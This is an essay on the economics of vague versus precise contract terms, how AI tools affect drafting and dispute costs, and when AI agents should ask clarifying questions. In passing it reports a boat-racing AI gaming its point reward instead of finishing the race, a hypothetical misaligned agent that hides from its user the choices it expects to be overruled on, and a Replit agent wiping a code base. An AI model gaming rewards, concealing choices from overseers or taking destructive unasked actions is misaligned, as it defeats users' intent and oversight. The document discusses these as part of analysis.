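*The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms* (Triantis 2002) had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Schwartz and Scott had argued that professors wrote vague provisions into American sales law to get the statute adopted, and that companies then had to contract around them. Triantis replies that companies put "reasonable", "good faith" and "best efforts" into their own contracts, so the drafters may have copied commercial practice. He adds that nobody had a theory precise enough to tell whether the statute was vaguer than it should be.

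He also argues that a contract can sensibly depend on a fact that would be too expensive to prove in full. In his example, a widget costs 10 dollars and is worth 13 to the buyer. Making it costs the seller either 12 or 14, and the contract excuses her if it costs 14. She can spend 1 dollar to present initial evidence that her cost is high. Rebutting that evidence costs the buyer 2 dollars if her claim is false and 4 if it is true. The seller would then have to spend another 5 to win.

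The buyer gains only 3 dollars from delivery, so he will rebut a false claim but not a true one. A low-cost seller would therefore have to spend 6 dollars to avoid a loss of 2, so she delivers the widget. A high-cost seller spends 1 dollar and is excused. Both outcomes are correct, although neither seller ever pays for full proof.

Triantis argues that uncertainty itself can be useful because it discourages parties from preparing evidence before any dispute. Suppose a seller can spend 100 dollars now on records supporting one possible excuse. There is a 50 percent chance of a dispute, and winning it would be worth 300 dollars. If the contract names that excuse, the records are worth 150 dollars on average, so she buys them. If a vague term makes the court equally likely to rely on any of three grounds, the records for each are worth only 50 dollars on average, so she spends the money on something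 more useful.

This advantage can disappear when the stakes are higher. If winning were worth 900 dollars, the seller would spend 100 on records under the precise term. Under the vague term, records for each ground would be worth 150, so she would prepare all three and spend 300.

Triantis also cites an argument by Ayres that the best default may be vaguer than most parties want. Courts tend to read a clause narrowly if it replaces a precise default with a vague one, so this change can be harder to make than the reverse. Suppose 900 pairs of parties want a precise term and 100 want a vague one. If replacing a vague default costs $50 and replacing a precise one costs $500, drafting costs total $45,000 under the vague default and $50,000 under the precise one.

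### Letting parties leave things open

Epstein argues in *Facilitating incomplete contracts* that the law should support some contracts that parties deliberately leave incomplete. Her example is two companies that agree to develop and sell a technology they have not yet fully conceived. They need a commitment strong enough to justify investing, but they can't describe the product. If a court refuses to enforce the agreement because it is indefinite, they lose that commitment. If the court enforces only the written words, they may have to invent details that will soon be wrong.

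She proposes that courts consider how the parties' intentions developed while they worked together, as well as what they intended at signing. She relies partly on evidence that detailed contracts can damage trust and reduce effort. Her proposal covers contracts where flexibility is especially useful, such as those for innovation, intellectual property licences and some public services, but not an ordinary sale of widgets.

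Schwartz and Scott give a reason to be cautious about using the parties' conduct in this way. A company may overlook a late delivery when little is at stake but want the deadline enforced in a crisis. Its behaviour in ordinary times is then poor evidence of what it wants in the case that reaches court. According to Triantis, Scott has also argued that bringing informal cooperation into court could destroy the flexibility that makes it useful. A partner might stop granting favours if a judge could later treat them as obligations.

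Some parties leave a point open because they disagree about it but want the rest of the deal to bind them. They lose the deal if a court refuses to enforce the agreement, and a court that fills the gap may impose a term one of them had rejected. They may prefer a court that enforces what they agreed and leaves them to negotiate the open point.

### Costs beyond the legal bill

The 450,000 dollars in the example covers only drafting. If some of the 900 deals were worth less than 500 dollars to the parties, the requirement to write A could stop them. A study of signed contracts would miss these deals, and neither Shavell's model nor Schwartz and Scott's argument includes an estimate of how many there are. This work also doesn't measure the cost of delay, which, as Thomas noted, can matter more than the lawyers' fees.

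The evidence is better on terms that people write before they know enough. The estimates from California's paving contracts show that exact quantities can be expensive to correct when they are wrong. But no penalty default had forced the state to name those quantities, so the estimates measure the cost of adapting a contract rather than the effect of a legal rule.

Forcing parties to specify terms may also produce clauses that convey no useful information. If every seller's form disclaims liability for unusual losses, a buyer learns nothing about a particular seller from the disclaimer. Similarly, an AI agent that won't start until a user answers its questions may learn little from hurried answers. In a related study, Nyarko found that templates largely determined whether contracts named a court for disputes. He did not test whether legal pressure to specify produces more clauses of this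 kind.

A penalty default does the most harm when people fail to replace it. In experiments by Russell Korobkin, law students advising imaginary clients tended to favour whatever term the law already supplied. Schwartz and Scott doubt that this applies to experienced firms. They cite John List's finding that the tendency to overvalue what one already has becomes negligible among people with intense trading experience. But even a small failure rate can be expensive. If 90 of the 900 A pairs forgot to write their term and lost 2,000 dollars each, the total cost of the B default would rise from 450,000 dollars to 585,000, even after subtracting the drafting costs they avoided.

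## Does cheap drafting and judging by AI change the balance?

Language models can lower both costs in Posner's equation, the cost of drafting a contract and the expected cost of disputes over it. Which cost falls further mostly determines whether parties should write more precise terms or vaguer ones. So far, there is much better evidence of savings in drafting than in deciding disputes.

### Writing and checking the words

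*Silicon Formalism*, by Eric Posner (not the Richard Posner of the equation) and Saran (2026), cites a 2025 experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues in which AI tools raised upper-level law students' productivity by about 30 percent to over 100 percent on tasks such as drafting letters and complaints. A ten-hour job would take just under eight hours at the low end of that range and less than five at the high end.

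Models also review contracts cheaply. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) cites an earlier test in which models were at least as accurate as junior lawyers, and faster and cheaper. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models judged 17 statements about each of 30 contracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 20 seconds and cost 9 cents per contract, while the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash took under 2 seconds and cost about 0.15 cents. Both were right roughly four times in five, which leaves about three wrong answers per contract, and paying a lawyer to find them will cost far more than the model's review.

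Errors in a finished clause can be hard to spot. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a test of four small models on 22 types of clause, warns that a clause can look professional and still be legally deficient. For example, a privacy clause may fail to separate the duties of the company that controls personal data from those of the company that processes it.

### Knowing what to ask for

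*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which introduces a language model for Japanese law, tests contract writing separately from the judgement behind it. In the first test, the model wrote a whole contract from a term sheet, which lists the main points of the deal, and scored 83 percent. In the second, it read one clause proposed by the other side and listed the client's risks and the points to negotiate. It found only 24 percent of the points on a checklist drawn from commentary by a lawyer-supervised committee. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger general model, found 48 percent. The model's scores on the two tests aren't on the same scale, and the second test gave no credit for good points the committee had missed, but the gap is large.

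The drafting test also starts from a term sheet, so somebody has already settled the main terms. Hwang's interviews suggest settling them can be the slow part, because a company's departments have to agree. A model can list events that might disrupt a delivery, but it can't determine which of those risks the company's managers would accept, or get the supplier to accept the rest.

Suppose that of the 2,000 dollars the supply company's page of exact duties costs, 800 goes to writing it and 1,200 to deciding on the duties and negotiating them. If a model made the writing free, the page would pay for itself once a dispute cost 150,000 dollars instead of 250,000. That would change the decision for some contracts, but not for the original one, where a dispute cost 100,000 dollars.

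Models may do more to lower the cost of reading contracts, which Rasmusen blamed for some missing terms. In his lumber example, Jones refused Smith's delivery offer because checking it would have taken too much of his time. If a model did the checking for 2 dollars instead of 10, Jones would gain 7 dollars on average by checking. Smith could then propose the clause and expect Jones to consider it. Cheaper reading could plausibly lead to more complete contracts in this way, but none of the studies of AI review tests this.

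### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private arbitrations, has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service covers two-party construction cases without live testimony, and both parties must opt in. The AAA trained the system on its past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

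The parties submit their documents, and the system summarises each side's position. Both sides check the summary before the system analyses the claims and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the reasoning, makes any necessary changes and signs the award.

The AAA claims that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45 percent and time by at least 20 to 25 percent, compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives a different AAA figure for time, a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, or 40 to 50 percent. Neither claim summarises completed cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both parties must consent to its use.

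The savings also apply to documents-only disputes, which were already fairly cheap to resolve. Disputes over efforts clauses, such as the Auris case, often depend on witness testimony, which a documents-only procedure leaves out. The AAA plans to extend the service to other types of dispute, but judging a witness's credibility would be a different task from the one it trained the system to do.

Legal challenges could use up some of the savings. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party alleged that a human arbitrator had let ChatGPT write parts of the award. The court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether that would have been improper. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has since set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI.

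### Asking a model what a contract means

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that judges use language models as well, to estimate what the parties meant by their words. They argued that this would give courts some of the accuracy of a full inquiry into context at a cost closer to that of reading the text, which would ease the conflict between Shavell's position and that of Schwartz and Scott.

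Critics first questioned whether models answer consistently. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 on 138 insurance scenarios that 1,338 people had already judged. In one, the question was whether a navigation system damaged inside a car counts as a car "accessory". Each scenario was put to the models in nine wordings, some of which differed only in asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Such small changes often reversed the answer, and the models' judgements correlated at best moderately with people's. The researchers point out that a litigant could pick the wording that favours its side.

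These were older models, and the method used only the first word of the answer, so the models couldn't reason before answering. Jonathan Choi (not the Choi of Choi and Triantis) ran a similar test on the somewhat newer GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,000 rewordings of each of five disputes. When Arbel and Hoffman (2026) reanalysed his figures in *Generative Gap Filling*, they found that GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3 percent of rewordings in two of the disputes and at most 9 percent in a third, but that the rate could be close to half in the other two. They add that the models' answers differed from the average human answer about as much as a typical person's did.

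In their own experiment, they tested whether models get the right answer. They hid one negotiated clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and had people and models choose among four outcomes. In one dispute, a rapper cancels a show after a fall, and the hidden clause entitles his agency to its commission anyway. Lay readers chose correctly 55 percent of the time and lawyers about 59 percent. Six leading models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, averaged 88 percent. An AI agent given a vague instruction has a similar task, since it must work out what its user left unsaid.

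Much of this success came from knowing what such contracts usually provide. The models still scored 68 percent with no contract to read. On a further 119 commercial contracts, they scored 87 percent overall, 94 percent when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default, and 60 percent when it did not. All six models missed the same five clauses, so comparing several models' answers is a weak way to catch one model's errors.

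The lawyers made the same mistake. One contract let a bottle maker charge a tea company for stock it had made based on a forecast. Hoffman reports in *Contract MadLibs* that only 37.5 percent of lawyers got this right, compared with 61.6 percent of lay readers, because many lawyers assumed that the buyer owed money only for signed purchase orders.

A high score on hidden clauses doesn't show that a model could apply a vague clause. The hidden clauses had definite content, which the rest of the document helped to reveal. The text of the Auris contract couldn't show whether merging two robot projects was commercially reasonable, because that depended on what Johnson & Johnson did later. Arbel and Hoffman treat material adverse change clauses and many efforts clauses as products of disagreement. If the parties never agreed on what "material" meant, there is no shared intention to recover. *Ambiguity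 Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly objects to judges asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word, because the question assumes one correct answer.

### Models as judges of rules and standards

Posner and Saran came closer to testing a vague term. They reused an experiment in which 61 American federal judges decided which state's law governed a car accident. Kansas law capped part of the damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law allowed the full $750,000. Some judges applied a rule that chose the law of the state where the accident happened. Others applied a standard that chose the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to mean the state where both parties lived.

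The judges reached the expected result 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. Older models did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it always followed the standard and never the rule. It apparently chose the state where the parties lived, whatever the law required. The instability Choi found in GPT-4.1 may therefore be a poor guide to newer models, although nobody has published results from running his test on them.

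A perfect score here is less impressive than it sounds, because the designers counted only one answer under the standard as right, and Posner and Saran doubt that only one was. The judges applied the damages cap less often than the law seemed to require, especially under the standard, and may have been using the discretion the standard gave them to compensate a badly injured woman. In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o likewise followed precedent in a war crimes case and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while human judges did not.

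This matters for parties who chose a vague term so that someone could later weigh the circumstances. If models apply "best efforts" the same way every time, the phrase will work more like a rule. A distributor could ask a model how much advertising it owes and save the lawyer's fee that Kaplow counted among the costs of standards, but both sides would lose some of the flexibility they wanted from the vague term. This is an inference from the experiment, which did not involve a contract.

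### Testing a contract before signing

Arbel and Hoffman suggest a "choice of model" clause, in which parties name an AI model, as they already name a governing law, and give weight to its reading of anything the contract leaves open. They predict that both sides would then run the draft through the model before signing, see how it would fill each gap, and revise the draft wherever they disliked the result. Accidental gaps would become rarer, and most remaining gaps would be deliberate.

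They also note that a party that says nothing after seeing the model's answer may be content with it, or may dislike it but fear that arguing would end the deal. A court would have to find out which by examining what each side ran through the model and what they discussed. Part of the saving on drafting would then be lost to litigation over this question.

Pre-testing could also make some deals harder to close, though Arbel and Hoffman don't emphasize this. One of Hwang's interviewees described vague wording that keeps everyone comfortable. Such wording works best while nobody knows who would win a dispute over it. Once both sides have seen a model's prediction that the buyer would probably win, the seller has a reason to renegotiate the wording.

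### Which cost falls further

Posner's equation implies that cheaper drafting should favour precise terms, but none of the AI studies measures whether contracts have become more precise. Cheaper disputes should favour vague terms, as Scott and Triantis predicted for arbitration long before language models existed. The invented figures below combine the two effects for the supply company, starting from the point where both versions of its contract cost the same.

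| What becomes cheaper | Drafting the page | Cost of a dispute | Total, vague | Total, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Drafting | 1,200 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 1,700 |
| Disputes | 2,000 | 150,000 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Both | 1,200 | 150,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Both, with 50 percent more disputes | 1,200 | 150,000 | 2,250 | 1,650 |

If both costs fall by 40 percent, the company saves money but has no reason to change its wording. If cheaper proceedings also attract more claims, the precise version is the better choice, as the last row shows.

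Choi and Triantis's screening model gives a reason to expect more claims, especially bad ones. In their example of an acquisition with a break-up fee, only the neglectful seller is deterred from suing if a lawsuit costs between $24 million and $36 million. A 40 percent saving, in the middle of the range the AAA claims, would cut a $30 million cost to $18 million, and both the careful and neglectful sellers would sue. Choi and Triantis did not write about AI, so this extends their argument.

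Greater accuracy could restore the screening effect of litigation costs. If an AI-assisted tribunal were right 90 percent of the time, instead of 60 percent like the court in the example, the careful seller would expect to win 54 million and the neglectful one 6 million. A cost of 18 million would then deter only the neglectful seller. A cheap tribunal is therefore dangerous mainly if it is no more accurate than the expensive one it replaces. No published test shows how accurate models are on questions like whether a company's decline is "material".

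Arbel and Hoffman expect less litigation, because a model's prediction would resolve some disputes in advance, but they acknowledge that they haven't worked out the wider effects. The AAA's Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding predicted outcome, could do this. In the earlier settlement example, the two sides could not settle once a trial cost each only 10,000 dollars, because their estimates of the award were too far apart. If a shared prediction moved the plaintiff's estimate to 78,000 and the defendant's to 72,000, any settlement between 68,000 and 82,000 would suit both. But the simulator uses only one side's submission, so two opponents who each use it may both become more confident.

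## When should an AI agent ask about a vague instruction?

People give AI agents vague instructions for some of the same reasons that companies sign vague contracts. A manager who tells an agent to "clear out the old project files" could define "old", list the exceptions and explain what to do with shared files. But writing all that down might take longer than clearing the folder by hand.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an incomplete contract to an AI system's reward function, which assigns a value to everything the system might do. Nobody can write a reward function that is right for every situation, just as nobody can write a complete contract. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished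 the race.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" finds that most of the reasons contracts are incomplete have a counterpart in AI. Designers can't think of every contingency, and each extra detail takes engineering work. Some goals are too hard to express in a form a system can learn. Designers may also plan to revise the rewards once they know more.

People usually fill gaps in contracts with unwritten terms. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. She walks around it because she knows the law and ordinary manners forbid breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think AI systems will need to consult outside norms, much as a court consults default rules.

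An agent that knows these norms doesn't need to ask about the vase, but norms don't settle every case. A worker moving boxes of medical equipment that patients urgently need should probably break the vase if she has to. An agent that relies on what people usually want will also fail most often when its user wants something unusual, just as the models that Arbel and Hoffman tested failed most often on unusual clauses.

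### How an instruction differs from a contract

A court usually reads a contract after something has gone wrong, whereas an agent has to both interpret its instruction and carry it out. The user corrects the agent's mistakes, often with a single sentence a minute later. The trouble a vague instruction causes later is therefore usually tiny compared with a lawsuit, although it can be serious if the agent has deleted something. The agent can also ask what the user meant before it acts.

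The parties to a contract have partly opposed interests. For example, a distributor that promises its best efforts keeps whatever it saves on advertising. An AI agent, however, should have no goals that conflict with its user's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider this difference important, but they note that an agent pursues the objective its designers actually gave it, which may not be what the user wants.

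They suggest that an agent's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that its goals match the user's, because a well-aligned agent loses little when the user overrules it. But the number of questions wouldn't be enough evidence, because a misaligned agent could ask about harmless choices and keep quiet about those it expected the user to overrule.

In *Why is Language Vague?*, Lipman (2025) examines whether vagueness still has any advantage when two people want exactly the same thing. In his example, a speaker describes Mr. X to a colleague who must pick him up at the airport. The colleague gets one guess, and can see who is taller than whom but can't measure anyone. The speaker knows Mr. X's height but has only two words to describe it.

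Their best plan is to use one word for heights above the median and the other for heights below it. The colleague then approaches either the tallest person or the shortest. If two other people are waiting and heights are evenly spread, the colleague finds Mr. X about 58 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the speaker used "tall" loosely, with a probability that rose steadily from zero for the shortest possible person to one for the tallest. The colleague would then find him only 50 percent of the time.

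Lipman proves that this holds generally. He treats a word as vague if the speaker sometimes uses it and sometimes doesn't when describing the same facts. The result is then an average over several precise languages, and an average can't be better than the best of them. (A precise word need not be very informative. "Over six feet" is precise, though it leaves out the inches.)

He thinks the standard model leaves out whatever makes vagueness useful, not that people should stop being vague. He suggests three possibilities. Vague words may take less effort to choose and understand. Speakers can't foresee every circumstance, which is why contracts contain phrases like "with all due speed". And people may have only a vague idea of what they want. All three apply to someone instructing an AI agent.

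Égré and Spector's *Explaining vague language* (2024) gives another answer, that vague words can be more informative than precise ones when the speaker is uncertain. Lipman replies that this assumes stating the uncertainty directly would be harder than using a vague word. If so, vagueness is again a way of saving effort.

The strategic reasons for vagueness mostly depend on a conflict of interest. Parties to a contract may leave a term out to hide bad news, or keep it vague to discourage weak claims. *Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) presents a model in which speakers are more deliberately vague when their interests conflict more with the listener's. A traveller has no reason to hide from her own agent that she prefers an aisle seat, so she doesn't need a penalty default to make her reveal it. But if a shop runs the agent, she might sensibly keep her maximum price to herself.

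### What a question is worth

Without the strategic reasons, the agent has to weigh the cost of asking against the cost of getting the task wrong. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question $a$ as

$$V(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big]-\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

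Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's answer, and $U(y)$ is how much the user values outcome $y$. The first term is the value the agent can expect if it hears the answer before acting. The second is the most it can expect if it acts now. The agent should ask if the difference is larger than the value lost by asking.

A question can reduce an agent's uncertainty and still be useless. In one example, a user requests a picture of a family having breakfast, and the agent could ask what food to show or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is probably more useful. If the user doesn't care about the table, the agent will learn something new from the answer, but it won't improve the picture.

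The formula becomes very simple if an instruction has two readings and the user's answer would settle which is right. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's preferred reading is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $q$ the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

$$pL > q$$

This is the same comparison that Posner's equation makes for contracts.

Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that "old project files" means files from finished projects, but there is a 10 percent chance that the manager meant files nobody has opened for a year. The agent will move the files to an archive, and if it moves the wrong ones, putting them back will take 20 dollars' worth of her time. Asking her would take 5 dollars' worth of her time and attention. Acting without asking costs 2 dollars on average, so the agent should go ahead. It should ask only if the chance of a mistake is above 25 percent.

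Now suppose the agent will delete the files permanently and a mistake would destroy work worth 10,000 dollars. With a 10 percent chance of misreading the instruction, the average loss from acting is 1,000 dollars, so the agent should ask. Even if it were 99.9 percent sure of its reading, the average loss would be 10 dollars, twice the 5 dollar cost of asking.

The agent may also be able to make the action reversible. If storing the files for a month before deleting them costs 1 dollar, the average total is 3 dollars, including the expected cost of restoring them, which is cheaper than asking.

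This works only if the manager notices the mistake. If she would miss it half the time, and each miss would cost her 200 dollars later, acting would cost 11 dollars on average. The agent should then ask, even though it could easily undo the move.

Small uncertainties can also add up to justify a question. If an instruction leaves ten details open and each carries an average loss of 2 dollars, none is worth a separate 5-dollar interruption. But a single message about all ten is worth sending if it costs the manager less than 20 dollars.

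### Asking first or being corrected later

An agent rarely knows these probabilities and costs, so it has to estimate them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that estimates them with a language model and needs no extra training.

In their question-answering tests, the model first lists five things the user might have meant and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five possible questions. For each question, it imagines how the user would reply under each interpretation, and estimates how good its final answer would be after hearing that reply. It also drafts an answer to give immediately and imagines how the user might correct it. REVOIR compares

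$$V^{\text{ask}}=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}\text{ after the reply}\big]-C_{\text{question}}-C_{\text{reply}}$$

with

$$V^{\text{act}}=R+\mathbb{E}\big[R'-C_{\text{correction}}\big]$$

and asks only if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is larger. $R$ is the expected value of acting now, and $R'$ is the value of trying again after a correction. If the user accepts the first attempt, there is no second one and the last term is zero. The costs depend on how much the user has to read and write. In the tests, messages cost nothing up to a word limit and increasingly more above it.

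Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns cover tests in which the user could correct an answer, and their counts include both corrections and questions.

| Method | Questions, no corrections | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
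|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| REVOIR, low word limit | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, high word limit | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 0.56 |
| Reduce uncertainty, high word limit | 9.1 | 0.54 | 10.2 | 0.56 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |

All the methods that ask questions get similar scores, so REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer. When the user can correct it, REVOIR can act and wait to see whether the user objects. With the high word limit, this reduces the total number of interruptions. With the low limit, it halves the number of questions but adds more corrections than the questions it saves. A model given the right answer to put in its own words scored only 0.62, so asking questions could not have improved the scores much.

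In a second test, agents prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions in this task satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. With the examples, REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Without them, it roughly matched that agent while asking an eleventh as many questions. So part of its success came from information about what people tend to want, as with the models that filled gaps in contracts.

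An agent can sometimes cover several readings of an instruction at once instead of asking which one the user meant. When a user asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. With enough reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. But the judge didn't penalise long answers, and an agent that has to book one flight can't cover several readings.

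### Many agents and one person

REVOIR covers one user with one task, but people increasingly supervise several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a procurement manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time.

In each period, an agent can search old orders for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also ask the manager a question, but the manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delay, searches, questions and answers all have a cost. The agent can keep working or searching while it waits for a reply, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

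Searching becomes less useful each time it fails. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the old orders contain the requirement, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14 percent chance. At some point the agent should stop searching and rely on the manager.

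Wang and colleagues show that it can be better for an agent with plenty of other work to ask its manager sooner, because it can work while it waits. An agent with nothing else to do would waste that time, so it has more reason to search for an answer first. In one of their numerical cases, an extra unit of work raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. Letting agents withdraw questions can also lower the total cost while giving the manager more questions to answer. A low number of questions is therefore poor evidence that an agent is using its manager's time well.

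The best order for a manager to answer agents' questions depends on all the tasks waiting. In one example, task A is urgent but its requirement is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its requirement probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first. But if there is a third task, C, that only she can resolve, she should start with B. The agent working on A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves her free for C.

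Working out the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. For example, suppose two agents can do nothing until their manager answers them, and each period of delay reduces the value of one task by 4 and the other by 1. If the manager is available half the time, the task that loses 1 per period should go second. It will wait two extra periods on average and lose 2 in value.

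Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method cost an average of 0.07 percent more than the best possible plan. It cost 18 percent less than always asking and 29 percent less than searching once and then asking. Always asking was 6 percent worse than the best plan when the manager was always available, but 60 percent worse when she was available a quarter of the time.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol agents choose suppliers from realistic documents. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, their method cost exactly as much as always asking. When she was rarely available, their method cost 11 percent less than always asking if searching was expensive and 27 percent less if it was cheap. Each figure comes from only ten sets of four tasks, and the savings varied widely between sets.

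The agents in this model never act on a guess, so the model can't show when guessing would be better than asking. But it does show that the 5-dollar question about old project files may cost more than 5 dollars. If answering it kept another agent waiting and the delay cost 20 dollars, the question would cost 25 dollars in total. The agent should then never ask before archiving the files, since a mistake would cost only 20 dollars even if it were certain to happen.

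### Four policies

An agent could follow a simpler policy than either of these methods. It could always ask, never ask, act on an assumption that it states to the user, or ask only when a mistake would be serious.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 vague instructions, of which 950 resemble the archiving task and 50 resemble the permanent deletion. The agent has a 10 percent chance of misreading each one. A note stating its assumption takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time to read, and halves the cost of a reversible mistake because the user catches it sooner. The note doesn't help with a deletion, because the files are gone by the time the user reads it.

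| Policy | Cost of questions and notes | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Never ask | 0 | 51,900 | 51,900 |
| State an assumption and act | 500 | 50,950 | 51,450 |
| Ask only if stakes are high | 250 | 1,900 | 2,150 |

Asking only about the deletions is by far the cheapest of the four options. The cost would fall to 1,675 dollars if the agent also stated its assumptions when it didn't ask. If none of the instructions were dangerous, the agent would do best to state its assumption every time and never ask.

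The threshold policy works only if the agent can tell which instructions are dangerous. If it mistook three of the 50 deletions for harmless tasks and went ahead without asking, the total cost would rise to 5,135 dollars, slightly more than if it always asked.

### The case for asking more often

An agent may also misjudge how likely it is to be right. If it thinks it has a 90 percent chance of being right about the archive but the true figure is 70 percent, acting costs 6 dollars on average and it should have asked. Thinking for longer may not fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request. They mostly tested small or older models, so current ones may behave differently.

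Users often don't know what they have left out. Lipman quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who pointed out that a person can do his best to write a ten-word telegram and still miss a clear improvement that someone else suggests. A good question can likewise raise a choice that the user hadn't considered.

Some questions are useful mainly because they lead to better ones. Asking what the breakfast picture is for may not change the picture directly, but the agent learns from the answer whether to ask about the table next. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue such questions, a limitation Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge.

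People can also fail to correct an agent that has misunderstood them. To check their simulated user, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read some of the conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Although the readers had a description of what the user had meant, they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, and six of those 10 conflicted with the description. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent shouldn't count on its user to catch every mistake.

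Rare, severe errors may matter more than all of this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 report that an AI agent from the software company Replit wiped a company's code base during a test run. An agent that can do such damage needs to judge the stakes correctly almost every time. Frequent questions can be a reasonable precaution while nobody knows how often it misjudges the stakes, even if most turn out to be unnecessary.

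### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document that describes how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which also sets out the values the company intends Claude to have. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version has five main values, including faithfulness to human intent. It clarifies how a model should understand what people want and use its judgement in unfamiliar situations, and revises the guidance on controlling side effects and telling users about them.

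OpenAI addressed vague instructions in two earlier versions of its Model Spec. The February 2025 version included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate," which is listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions "as appropriate".

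In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* put more weight on acting without asking. It said the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. This is close to the threshold policy, since an agent that keeps its actions reversible has less need to ask.

"As appropriate" is itself a vague term. OpenAI could have listed the situations in which a model should ask a question, but its models receive so many different requests that any list would have left out most of those situations.

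## What do tests show about agents' questions and the burden on users?

The phrase "as appropriate" leaves each model to judge when a question is worth asking. Researchers usually test this judgement by taking a complete instruction, removing or blurring a detail, and scoring the agent's work against the original. They pick details that matter, so the tests measure how much a missing detail harms the agent's work, but not how often real instructions lack such a detail.

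### Missing goals and missing rules

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared directory, and wrote six incomplete versions of each. Each version blurred or omitted the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or a constraint (such as which files are off limits). In one task, the complete instruction is to count the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the instruction is to produce some suitable summary. When the goal is missing, the instruction names the file but not what to produce.

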